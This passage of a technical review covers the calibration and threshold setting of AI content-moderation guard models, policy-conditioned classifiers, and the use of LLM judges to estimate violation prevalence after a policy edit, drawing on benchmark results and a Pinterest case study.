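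Hu later found similar problems in newer models. Six general-purpose language models were all overconfident as moderators. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but they did not change any decisions, so Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 85% of benign items. Dedicated guard models were better calibrated on average, but some missed many harmful items. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of them, much as a classifier misses content when a policy edit adds categories it never learned.

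Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured 13 guard models on seven datasets and found average calibration errors from 8.8 to 25.8 points. The largest Qwen3Guard model was the best overall at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, but its calibration error averaged 13.8 points and ranged from 3.2 to 26.9 across datasets. Different labeling rules and base rates probably explain part of that range. The researchers' own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average error. It hides some of the words in a text and compares how well it can restore them if it assumes the text is safe and if it assumes the text is unsafe. Its score treats the two labels as equally common, so it would still need a base-rate correction on real traffic.

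The closest test to a policy edit comes from Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*. They tested guard models on two benchmarks, PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench, in which the correct label depends on a policy supplied with each item. The smallest Qwen3Guard model had calibration errors of 41.4 and 39.5 points on these, compared with 2 to 9 points on ordinary prompts and responses. Pham and colleagues then trained their own version of that model and tried several ways to calibrate it:

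| Calibration method | Error on PolicyGuardBench | Error on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 25.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 20.7 | 12.3 |
| Calibration during training | 10.0 | 5.9 |

They fitted the temperature on their own validation data, not on labels for the unfamiliar policies. Temperature scaling removed about half the error, presumably the part due to general overconfidence. Calibrating the model during training reduced the error more. Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, conversations and records of AI agents at work, then penalized the model when its confidence in one version differed from its average accuracy across the others. Because this method requires retraining, it can help prepare a model for new policies but isn't a quick fix after a policy is edited.

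### A benchmark with three cut-offs

Most of these studies measure calibration against one set of labels. Ding and colleagues' FlexBench tests what happens when the cut-off moves, using five severity tiers and three levels of strictness. Its items come from public safety datasets and cover seven kinds of risk, including violence, illegal activity, privacy and misinformation. A language model proposed a category and tier for each item, two human annotators checked them in turn, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. This process raised the annotators' speed from about 25 items an hour to 90. The model's labels agreed with human ones for 70% of prompts and 63% of responses.

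For each guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", the researchers chose a separate threshold for each level of strictness, using a 400-item validation set. They gave general-purpose language models written instructions instead. The table shows F1 scores at the strict, moderate and loose levels. The last row shows the F1 score for flagging everything, calculated from the share of violations at each level.

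| Method | Prompts: strict / moderate / loose | Responses: strict / moderate / loose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with instructions | 71.0 / 77.6 / 71.3 | 74.1 / 81.3 / 76.9 |
| Doubao-1.8 with instructions | 78.1 / 79.9 / 73.8 | 73.5 / 81.2 / 73.7 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 83.0 / 75.2 / 67.1 | 69.2 / 81.2 / 79.5 |
| BingoGuard 8B | 81.8 / 72.5 / 68.3 | 74.8 / 78.4 / 76.6 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.8 / 74.4 / 59.2 | 66.7 / 54.5 / 74.6 |
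| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.7 / 54.0 / 56.6 | 66.7 / 70.5 / 69.7 |
| FlexGuard, rubric thresholds | 80.6 / 83.6 / 76.6 | 75.8 / 83.2 / 77.0 |
| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 / 83.1 / 78.3 | 75.8 / 82.7 / 82.4 |
| Flagging everything | 66.7 / 54.5 / 40.0 | 66.7 / 54.5 / 40.0 |

Moving the threshold can help considerably. On prompts under the loose level, Qwen3Guard scored 54.8 in its built-in strict mode and 67.1 with a tuned threshold, though its built-in loose mode scored almost as high, at 66.7.

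Tuning for F1 can also produce a useless threshold. Llama Guard 3's score of 66.7 under the strict level is exactly what it would get by flagging every item. WildGuard's scores on responses also match flagging everything under both the strict and moderate levels. Its untuned decisions scored 77.5 under the moderate level, so tuning lowered its score by 23 points. Either the validation items were misleading or the figure is a mistake. If the 400 validation items have the same balance as the test set, they include at most 100 violations under the loose level. With 100 violations, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

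### Training a score to follow severity

Ding and colleagues built FlexGuard to make thresholds easier to move. It gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100, and they trained it so that more severe content would get a higher score. Public training data usually has only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, so they had to create severity scores in several steps:

1. A large language model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, read each training example with a detailed rubric and gave it a score from 0 to 100.
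2. The researchers rescaled that score to fit the original label, using 0 to 40 for safe items and 40 to 100 for unsafe ones. A raw score of 70 became 28 if the label was "safe" and 82 if it was "unsafe".
3. An 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, learned to write out its reasoning and then give a risk category and a score.
4. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for the right category and for a score close to the target. The category was worth +1 or −1, and the score between +2 and −2 depending on the size of the error.

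In a sample of 1,000 items, the large model's scores rose with the severity tiers that people assigned, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for prompts and 0.81 for responses. It chose the same label as human annotators for 69.9% of prompts, and rescaling raised this to 72.1%.

The operator can set FlexGuard's threshold from the rubric or by tuning it on labeled data. The rubric gives each tier a range of 20 points, so the thresholds for the strict, moderate and loose levels are 20, 40 and 60, which requires no new labels. To tune the threshold, the operator tries every value on labeled validation items and keeps the one with the highest F1. Averaged over the three levels, tuning raised F1 from 80.3 to 81.8 on prompts and from 78.7 to 80.3 on responses. Most of the gain came from strict prompts and loose responses, while tuning made the results slightly worse under the moderate level.

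With tuned thresholds, FlexGuard averaged 4.5 points higher than the next best method on prompts (Doubao-1.8) and 2.9 points higher than the next best on responses (GPT-5). Its worst result on responses was only 1 point better than BingoGuard's worst. On public benchmarks with one fixed set of labels, it performed about as well as the best existing guard models, so its advantage is mainly in adapting to different cut-offs.

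To find out which parts of the training mattered, Ding and colleagues tested simpler versions. These are the average F1 scores on responses:

| Version | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained on "safe" and "unsafe" labels only | 64.6 |
| Trained on random scores drawn to match those labels | 58.5 |
| Trained on rubric scores | 75.3 |
| Trained on rescaled rubric scores | 77.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with the category reward only | 65.8 |
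| Full method | 80.3 |

The improvement came from information about severity, which let the model rank mild content below severe content. Using a score from 0 to 100 did not help by itself, since the version trained on random scores did worse than the one trained on two labels. For the invented platform, old labels distinguishing severe, borderline and benign posts would therefore be valuable training data even while the policy allowed borderline posts.

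The comparison probably favors FlexGuard because it was trained with the same rubric that the researchers used to label the benchmark, while the other guard models were trained with other definitions of harm. The instructions for the general-purpose models, as printed in the paper, are also identical for the strict and moderate levels on prompts, and for the moderate and loose levels on responses. If the researchers used them in that form, GPT-5 and Doubao received no information about which of those levels applied.

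Ding and colleagues note that they worked only in English, drew their training data from two public collections and tried only one reinforcement learning algorithm. They advise operators to recalibrate the thresholds for their own policies. FlexBench's three levels differ only in where they cut a single severity scale, whereas a policy edit that adds a category or an exemption changes which content counts as severe. A model trained on the old rubric would need new scores to reflect the edit.

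## Classifiers that read the policy as an input

A policy-conditioned classifier receives the policy text along with each item and judges the item against that text. The operator can change the rule by editing the text, without changing the model.

In the notation used earlier, X is now the item together with the policy text, and the correct label for that pair never changes. A wish that somebody would come to harm is always allowed when paired with the invented platform's old policy and always a violation when paired with the new one. A policy edit is therefore a traffic shift rather than a rule change, since every item now comes with policy text that may be new to the model. This helps only if the model has learned how labels depend on the policy text. If it has mostly learned what harmful content looks like, it will keep giving the old labels.

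### Training a model to use the text

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two downloadable models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, that take a policy and a piece of content, write out their reasoning and then give a verdict. They were developed from an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts the text as it learns more about the risks. Adjusting the text takes less time than retraining a classifier.

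Reasoning about every item takes a lot of compute. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute. OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first in some areas and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they select. After a policy edit, the small classifier can miss newly banned content because it learned from old labels. Even if the invented platform sent posts with high and medium scores to a policy-reading model that made no mistakes, recall would be at most the 84.5% achieved by lowering the threshold, or 28% if the newly banned posts scored like benign ones.

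OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models with several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the verdict under every policy matched the gold set. The larger model got 46.3% of items right, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. Accuracy on each policy is higher than these figures. With five policies per item, for example, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% per policy if the errors were independent. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, so an operator who collects that many labels under the new policy may want to retrain.

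In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on posts that each appear many times, with a different policy each time and often a different label. The model therefore can't fit the data just by learning which posts look harmful. For each of seven kinds of harm, they wrote a moderate policy and four variants ranging from permissive to strict. For some kinds of harm, they also deleted single definitions or protected groups, which produced 15 to 25 policies for each.

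This training works only if each policy is unambiguous. To find ambiguities, Chakrabarti and colleagues had one language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, and had a second system label the same posts under both wordings. They read the posts whose labels differed, revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. An operator could run the same check on a draft policy edit. If rewording it changes many labels, either the policy is unclear or the model is too sensitive to phrasing.

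On posts and policy variants held out from training, CoPE's F1 was 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment, compared with 87% and 30% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The held-out policies were variants of those in the training data, so these results are better evidence of how CoPE handles edits that tighten or loosen a familiar rule than of how it handles edits that add a category.

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026) reduces the policy to a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. An accompanying instruction can set how strict the model should be. The 3-billion-parameter model computes a score from its logits for "yes" and "no", just as other guard models do for "unsafe" and "safe", and flags anything above 0.5. To teach it fine distinctions, the researchers had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each violated one category but not a closely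 related one. They then paired each rewritten text with one question whose answer was "yes" and another whose answer was "no".

They tested Shieldstral on categories they had designed separately from the training ones. Its F1 was 91.3%, slightly below the 94.1% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a much larger model that writes out its reasoning. On a validation set, a version trained only on public data had an F1 of 61.1%, lower than the roughly 77% from flagging everything. Adding the rewritten texts raised the F1 to 84.4%. The test categories differ by type of harm but not by severity, so the results give no evidence about edits that move a severity cut-off, like the invented platform's.

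*PolicyShiftGuard* describes a model for images that learns in two stages. The first stage shuffles the order and names of the policies so that the model can't rely on a rule's position. The second uses matched pairs: the same image appears once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that permits it. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the training adds a pairwise loss:

pair loss = max(0, m − [score under blocking policy − score under permitting policy])

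The score measures how strongly the model favors blocking, and m is the gap the developers require. If m is 1 and the two scores are 2.0 and 1.6, the loss is 0.6. Raising both scores by the same amount leaves the loss at 0.6, so the model can reduce it only by responding to the difference between the policies.

Further training on the matched examples helped only when it included the pairwise loss. With the loss, the 7-billion-parameter version's average F1 rose from 72.9 after the first stage to 76.9. Without it, the average fell to 59.2.

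### One image under several policies

PolicyShiftBench, the accompanying benchmark, has 2,000 test cases but only 265 images, and nearly every image is a violation in some cases and allowed in others. Its main measure, the Policy Shift Score, compares pairs of cases with the same image and kind of risk but different correct labels. A pair counts only if the model gets both right. The table shows averages over two halves of the benchmark, one with policies similar to PolicyShiftGuard's training data and one with held-out policies.

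| Model | Type | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 20.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General | 49.4 | 27.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guardrail | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B | Guardrail | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | Guardrail | 59.2 | 3.2 |
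| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | Guardrail | 66.7 | 64.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | Guardrail | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, yet it handles only 3.2% of the policy changes correctly, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.4. F1 can hide this gap because about half the cases are violations, so a model that blocked every image would have an F1 of about 67 but a Policy Shift Score of zero. Any model that gave each image a fixed verdict would also have a Policy Shift Score of zero, because it would get one side of each pair wrong. Random guessing would get both verdicts right a quarter of the time, so scores far below 25 suggest that the verdict depends on the image and hardly at all on the policy. Some failures, however, may come from naming the wrong kind of risk, since the required answer includes the type of risk.

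After a policy edit, the results on held-out policies matter most. On those, PolicyShiftGuard-7B's F1 was 67.0, down from 86.8 on familiar policies and below Gemini 3 Flash's 74.2. PolicyShiftGuard-7B still had the higher Policy Shift Score, 70.4 to 55.9, and took 0.16 seconds per image, compared with about 6 for Gemini 3 Flash. Its second training stage raised its Policy Shift Score on held-out policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8. The held-out policies share a format and a set of image attributes with the training policies, which probably favors PolicyShiftGuard over models that weren't trained on either.

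Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, had people label one set of images under five policies. The policies in their benchmark, SafeEditBench, range from one that allows everything to one that 59% of the images violate. In their main comparison, GLM-4V-9B, a general model, had the highest F1 under the strictest policy, at 73.4. Flagging every image would have scored 74.2. GLM-4V-9B seems to have flagged nearly every image, since it also flagged all of them under the policy that allows everything.

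Piao and colleagues also show that ordinary training can make a model less responsive to the policy text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with labels from a single policy, then tested it under all five. After training on the most permissive policy, it labeled every image safe, whichever policy it was given. Training on the strictest policy raised its F1 under that policy from 70.3 to 84.4 but lowered its accuracy under the most permissive one from 47.5% to 40.7%. Reinforcement learning on the same labels changed the model's behavior less, but the model still didn't follow the other policies well.

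A similar problem affects Llama Guard on real posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested models with increasingly detailed versions of Bluesky's policy. The added detail made general models flag less, and their F1 rose by up to 25%. Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it came from, and giving it the full policy didn't close the gap.

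### Deleting the rule that an item breaks

A model could respond to the policy's overall tone, or to the mere presence of rules, without checking which rule applies. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested for this by taking items that violate a policy and deleting from the policy only the rules those items break, which should make every item safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to safe for 64% of items, and for 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model built to follow custom policies, changed its verdict for only 36%.

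When the whole policy was deleted, however, all three models called almost everything safe, and F1 fell below 6%. DynaGuard therefore needs some rules in its input to flag an item, but it often flags the item even when the relevant rule is missing. Li and colleagues suspect that its specialized training weakened an ability that general models keep. The comparison can't establish this, because the models differ in more than their training for custom policies.

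Some verdicts may flip after a deletion because the prompt changed at all, rather than because a particular rule is missing. When Li and colleagues merely reordered the rules, Qwen3-4B gave consistent verdicts only 80% of the time and DynaGuard 87%, and DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. A model that seldom flags anything will also tend to answer "safe" after a deletion, and Qwen3-4B's F1 with the full policy was only 26.9%. An operator running this test should count only items that the model flagged under the full policy, and compare the result with what happens when an irrelevant rule is deleted.

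Li and colleagues built a guard model that must name the rules a flagged item breaks. They paired the training examples with varied lists of policies so that memorizing a rule's position would not help. The model averaged 84.5% accuracy. It ran about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with reasoning because it compresses its reasoning into 10 internal steps instead of writing it out. Because the model names the rules, an operator who edits a policy can search for flags that cite a changed rule.

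### Exceptions and unfamiliar frameworks

Real policies contain exceptions and conditions, and an edit may rewrite several of them at once. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply such policies, using 1,000 conversations with three policies each. The easiest policies consist of about 16 independent rules on average. The next level adds exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that make it stricter. The hardest policies keep this structure but express it in a fictional framework with invented terms, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. The model must list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven.

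The table gives the percentage of conversations for which the list was exactly right, first when the model read the whole policy and then when it judged one rule at a time.

| Model | Method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
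| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

On a looser measure that tolerates a few wrong rules, checking one rule at a time raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's average over the three levels from 23.6% to 52.4%, but GPT-5.5's only from 54.2% to 55.5%. The smaller model seems able to apply many rules individually but has trouble combining them. This doesn't explain the results on the fictional frameworks, where both models still did poorly when checking one rule at a time.

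Exact matching is a severe test. With 33 rules per policy, GPT-5.5's 12.9% would correspond to about 94% accuracy on each rule if errors were independent, and most moderation systems only need to detect whether an item breaks any rule. Few policy edits replace the whole vocabulary, and the middle level is closer to an edit that adds an exemption. At that level, models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, although the rest of the conversation ruled it out. On the invented platform, a model with this weakness might let through a real threat because it mentions a newspaper.

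Judging one rule at a time would take an average of 29 and 33 model runs per item at the two harder levels, because each rule needs its own run. Zhang and colleagues had also gathered the parts of the policy relevant to each rule beforehand, which an operator would have to do again after every edit. Strong models can use more reasoning instead. Raising GPT-5.5 from its lowest effort setting to its highest improved its result on the looser measure by 14.5 points for fictional frameworks and 5.5 for exceptions and conditions, but hardly changed it for independent rules.

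### Testing an edited policy before it takes effect

An operator can run similar tests on a real edit without labeling any traffic, because the two policy texts determine the correct answers:

1. Write or collect items whose label the edit should change, along with similar items whose label should stay the same.
2. Run the unchanged model on all of them, first with the old text and then with the new one. Count an item as correct only if both verdicts are right.
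3. Delete the new clause from the new text and nothing else. The verdicts should return to what they were.
4. Reorder and reword the rules. No verdict should change.

For the invented platform, the test might use 100 borderline posts, whose label changes, and 50 severe and 50 benign posts as controls. A model that has always flagged borderline posts would get every item right under the new text, so its failure would show only in the run with the old text. Another model might become stricter about everything when given a longer list of bans. It would label every borderline post correctly, and its errors would show only on the benign controls.

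Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Guard*, ran a test of this kind on a small classifier that checks the actions of AI agents. They edited five kinds of rule, for example cutting the time an agent may keep data from 90 days to 30. The test had 30 cases whose label should change and 30 controls whose label should stay the same. The classifier has two outputs. The one that chooses between "compliant" and "violation" labelled 21 of the 30 changed cases and all the controls correctly. The one that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" labelled all 30 changed cases correctly but only 24 controls. Its six errors, which a test without controls would have missed, were cases of keeping data for 14 days that it marked as unsafe although the rules allowed them.

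Small tests like this can't measure error rates precisely enough when violations are rare. If a model wrongly flags none of 100 benign controls, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 3%. On the invented platform, a 3% rate would mean almost 2,900 wrongly flagged posts in every 100,000, compared with 4,000 violations. With 30 controls, the rate could be almost 10%.

The chosen examples may also be easier than real traffic or contain more violations. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84% of which were unsafe. With the same policy text, its F1 was 0.60 on random posts, 2.7% of which were unsafe. A general test set may not cover the edited rule at all. When the researchers asked the open model Gemma 4 to cite the parts of the policy behind its verdicts on the moderated posts,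 it cited only half of the 177 rules.

A classifier can also pass the test when the policy text doesn't match what the policy team meant. If the team writes both the edit and the test items, it may overlook the same ambiguity in both. Asking reviewers who didn't draft the edit to label the test items would reveal some of these ambiguities with little effort.

### Verdicts that follow the text and scores that don't

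A model can pass every test above and still have badly calibrated scores. The tests check only which side of the threshold an item falls on, whereas calibration also depends on the base rate, which the policy text doesn't contain. Suppose a model's scores are calibrated on data in which half the items are violations. By the correction formula for base-rate shifts, a score of 0.90 would mean an 8% chance of a violation at a base rate of 1%, and 27% at a base rate of 4%. The operator would need different corrections under the old and new policies, even if the model followed both texts equally well.

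The correction may not be enough, because the model can also be more confident about familiar rules than about new ones. Pham and colleagues found that every public guard model they tested had a calibration error above 30 percentage points on at least one of three unfamiliar benchmarks: the two policy benchmarks mentioned earlier and one with records of AI agents at work. Each policy benchmark has its own items and policies, so a higher error could come from harder content, a different base rate or the unfamiliar rules.

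Nobody seems to have published a measurement of calibration on the same content under two versions of a policy. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard gives accuracy and F1. The CoPE study gives precision, recall and F1 for a model that answers with a single 0 or 1. PolicyShiftBench has suitable items because it pairs the same images with different policies, but its published results cover only verdicts. FlexBench applies three levels of strictness to the same items, but it compares F1 scores rather than calibration.

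Average calibration error would not be enough for such a measurement. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) covers six datasets and shows that a low average error doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. The risk of letting content through depends on the error among items below the threshold, which an average over all items can hide. Lek and colleagues add another useful measure, the share of items that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard made many of these errors despite its strong ranking. After a policy edit, an operator could count such errors separately for reclassified content.

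An operator who has relabeled a random sample of traffic can have the model score the same posts with each policy text, then compare each set of scores with the matching labels. In a sample of 2,000 posts, the invented platform would have about 20 violations under the old policy and 80 under the new one. These are enough to show whether the average score rises from about 1% to about 4%, as it should, but too few to check the calibration of each score band.

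## Language-model judges in place of fresh human labels

An LLM judge is a language model that reads the policy text and labels items in place of a person. It may be the same kind of model as a policy-conditioned classifier, but the classifier has to score all traffic quickly, while the judge labels only a sample and so can be larger and slower. The policy is part of the judge's prompt, an approach that *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes, so the judge can start labeling current posts as soon as the new policy text is ready.

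### One sample, two policy texts

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of current traffic, regardless of how the classifier scored it.
2. Have the judge label every item under the old text and, in a separate run, under the new one.
3. Count the labels that change in each direction to estimate the reclassified share.
4. Compare the deployed classifier's flags with the judge's new labels to estimate recall and precision.

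The result is the same kind of table experts produce by relabeling a gold set, but it describes current traffic and can cover far more items.

To estimate recall, the operator needs the judge to label unflagged posts as well as flagged ones. Most flagged posts are violations, but on the invented platform, a judge that read only those would find just 900 of the 3,000 newly banned posts. Even if the operator left out only the low score band, recall would appear to be 53% instead of 45%, because 620 missed violations would not be counted.

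A purely random sample has a different drawback. It spends 92% of the judge's effort on the low band, where violations are rare. Weighted sampling draws more heavily from the other bands and then counts each item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Suppose the platform draws 1,000 posts from each band and the judge makes no mistakes. It finds about 652 violations in the high band, 292 in the medium band and 7 in the low band, or 31.7% of the sample. Weighting each band by its share of traffic gives the true base rate:

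2.76% × 65.2% + 5.42% × 29.2% + 91.82% × 0.68% = 4.0%

This method works even if the classifier's scores are poor, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Poor scores only make the estimate less precise. Here each violation found in the low band represents about 92 posts in every 100,000, so finding eight instead of seven would raise the estimated base rate by 0.09 percentage points.

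### Correcting for the judge's errors

Real judges do make mistakes. A judge's sensitivity is its true positive rate, and its specificity is 1 minus its false positive rate. If the true base rate is 4%, a judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99% marks 3.4% of traffic correctly and 0.96% wrongly, for a total of 4.36%. The adjusted count recovers the true rate. Applied to a judge, it goes by the name of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for LLM judges:

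(0.0436 − 0.01) / (0.85 − 0.01) = 0.040

As before, when violations are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can distort the corrected rate. If the judge's specificity is really 98%, it marks 5.32% of traffic and the same correction returns 5.1%. An error in sensitivity matters less. If the true sensitivity is 75% instead of 85%, the correction returns 3.5%.

The error rates must therefore be right for the new policy. A judge that rarely mistakes an allowed post for an explicit threat may do worse at recognizing a wish that somebody would come to harm. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied a similar problem, in which evaluators measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. The correction divides by a quantity called Youden's J, which is low for a weak judge, so the same mismatch in error rates then distorts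 the estimate more. In the example above, J is 0.84 and the one-point mistake about specificity adds 1.1 points to the estimate. With a J of 0.3, it would add 3.2. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Reusing error rates in that subject could even lead evaluators to conclude with confidence that the wrong model is better. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately in each setting and comparing the results. An operator can do the same for the old and new policies, using a small set of items that experts have labeled under both.

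Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how to divide those expert labels. Their rule sets the ratio of allowed to violating items at about

(1/marked share − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

For the invented platform this is nearly six allowed posts for each violating one, because the estimate depends so heavily on specificity.

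They also ask when using the judge is better than having the experts estimate the base rate alone. With 1,000 expert labels on random posts and unlimited judging, the corrected estimate on the platform has a standard error of 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.62 for the experts alone. But at the old base rate of 1%, using the same judge raises the standard error from 0.31 to 0.40 points. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, none of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

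Small validation sets can make the correction meaningless. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's specificity as 91 out of 94, or 96.8%, and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge marked less than 3.2% of items. With 94 items, the true specificity could be from about 91% to 99%, a range wider than the invented platform's base rate. In a more extreme case, from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23, so the correction returns zero or less whatever the true rate is.

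### Pinterest's daily measurements

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run every day at Pinterest for over a year. It measures the share of views that go to violating content, so a post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one. The chance of sampling a post is proportional to

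views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from Pinterest's enforcement models. The constant keeps low-scoring posts in the sample, and posts without a score receive a stand-in value, such as the day's median. Weighting each post by the inverse of its sampling probability then removes the effect of the scores from the estimate. In three policy areas, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in samples that used the scores as in samples based on views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in a week's average prevalence, relative to its usual level.

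When Dobi and colleagues simulated progressively worse risk scores, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but their confidence intervals became up to 63% wider. Relying too heavily on good scores also widened the intervals. Raising the scores to the fourth power made the intervals 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary scores, because a few unlikely selections dominated each estimate.

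The judge receives the post, an expert-reviewed policy description, and a prompt asking for a label, a reason and a confidence level. Before Pinterest launches a measurement, it compares the judge's labels with an expert gold set, and the judge's prevalence estimate with one from a majority vote of three human reviewers. Both differences must fall within limits set for that policy. The table shows results on the gold sets in two policy areas, in percentage points relative to a single trained non-expert reviewer.

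| Labeler | Area A: recall / false positive rate / F1 | Area B: recall / false positive rate / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority vote | +3.3 / −1.9 / +3.4 | +2.8 / −1.3 / +2.7 |
| Three LLM judgments, majority vote | −5.0 / −2.7 / −1.8 | −0.4 / +0.6 / −0.6 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 / −2.7 / −3.8 | −7.5 / −0.6 / −4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 / +3.3 / +0.2 | +8.2 / +3.7 / +2.4 |
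| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 / −2.7 / −8.8 | −4.1 / +2.1 / −4.1 |

Gemini has a higher F1 than the LLM majority in both areas, but it would probably be the worse choice for measuring prevalence. If its extra 3.3 points of false positives carried over to ordinary traffic, they would outnumber the real violations in a policy area with a base rate of 1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, even a false positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the measured prevalence. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false positives.

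The company normally reports the judge's rate without correction. It applies the Rogan–Gladen formula when the judge's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the judge's bias is nearly as large as the smallest change the system can detect. On the invented platform, the judge's false positive rate is nearly a quarter of the measured prevalence, so the correction would apply.

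After launch, people check a random part of each day's sample, and Pinterest periodically tests the judge on refreshed gold sets. Pinterest keeps the model version fixed where it can and stores the prompt, policy and model version with every label. If prevalence jumps, the system labels the same posts again and experts review the positives that contributed most to the jump. When its policy changes, Pinterest sometimes relabels older samples to keep the prevalence series comparable. But the paper gives no before-and-after figures for an actual policy change, and Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence confidential, so outsiders can't tell how well the judge adapted.

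### When the judge and the classifier make the same mistakes

An estimate of the classifier's recall depends on the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and on whether the judge's errors are related to the classifier's. In every 100,000 posts on the invented platform, the judge misses 600 violations and wrongly marks 960 allowed posts as violations. If these errors are independent of the classifier's, the classifier flags about 1,540 of the 4,360 posts that the judge marks, and its recall appears to be 35% instead of the true 45%.

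Now suppose the classifier makes every mistake that the judge makes. It misses all 600 violations that the judge misses, and the 960 allowed posts that the judge wrongly marks as violations are exactly the allowed posts that the classifier flagged. The classifier's recall then appears to be 63%, and its precision appears to be 100% when it is really 65%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases. To correct for this, the operator has to measure the judge's error rates separately on flagged and unflagged posts and adjust the results for each group before combining them. Experts must also read some posts on which the judge and the classifier agree, because reviewing only the disagreements would never reveal a shared mistake.

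Some sharing is likely. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked ten LLM judges, built from five open models with two prompts each, to choose the better of two responses. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21. The effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5

Stronger judges were more accurate but shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance.

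The evidence is mixed on whether using a judge from another company reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. Among frontier models, Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated about as strongly across companies (0.42) as among Google's own models (0.40). The correlation between frontier models and small open ones was only 0.07. Using a different type of model doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialized decision models tested. These studies compared judges with each other, not with a deployed safety classifier. A small classifier trained on old human labels may share fewer errors with an LLM judge than a policy-conditioned model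 does.

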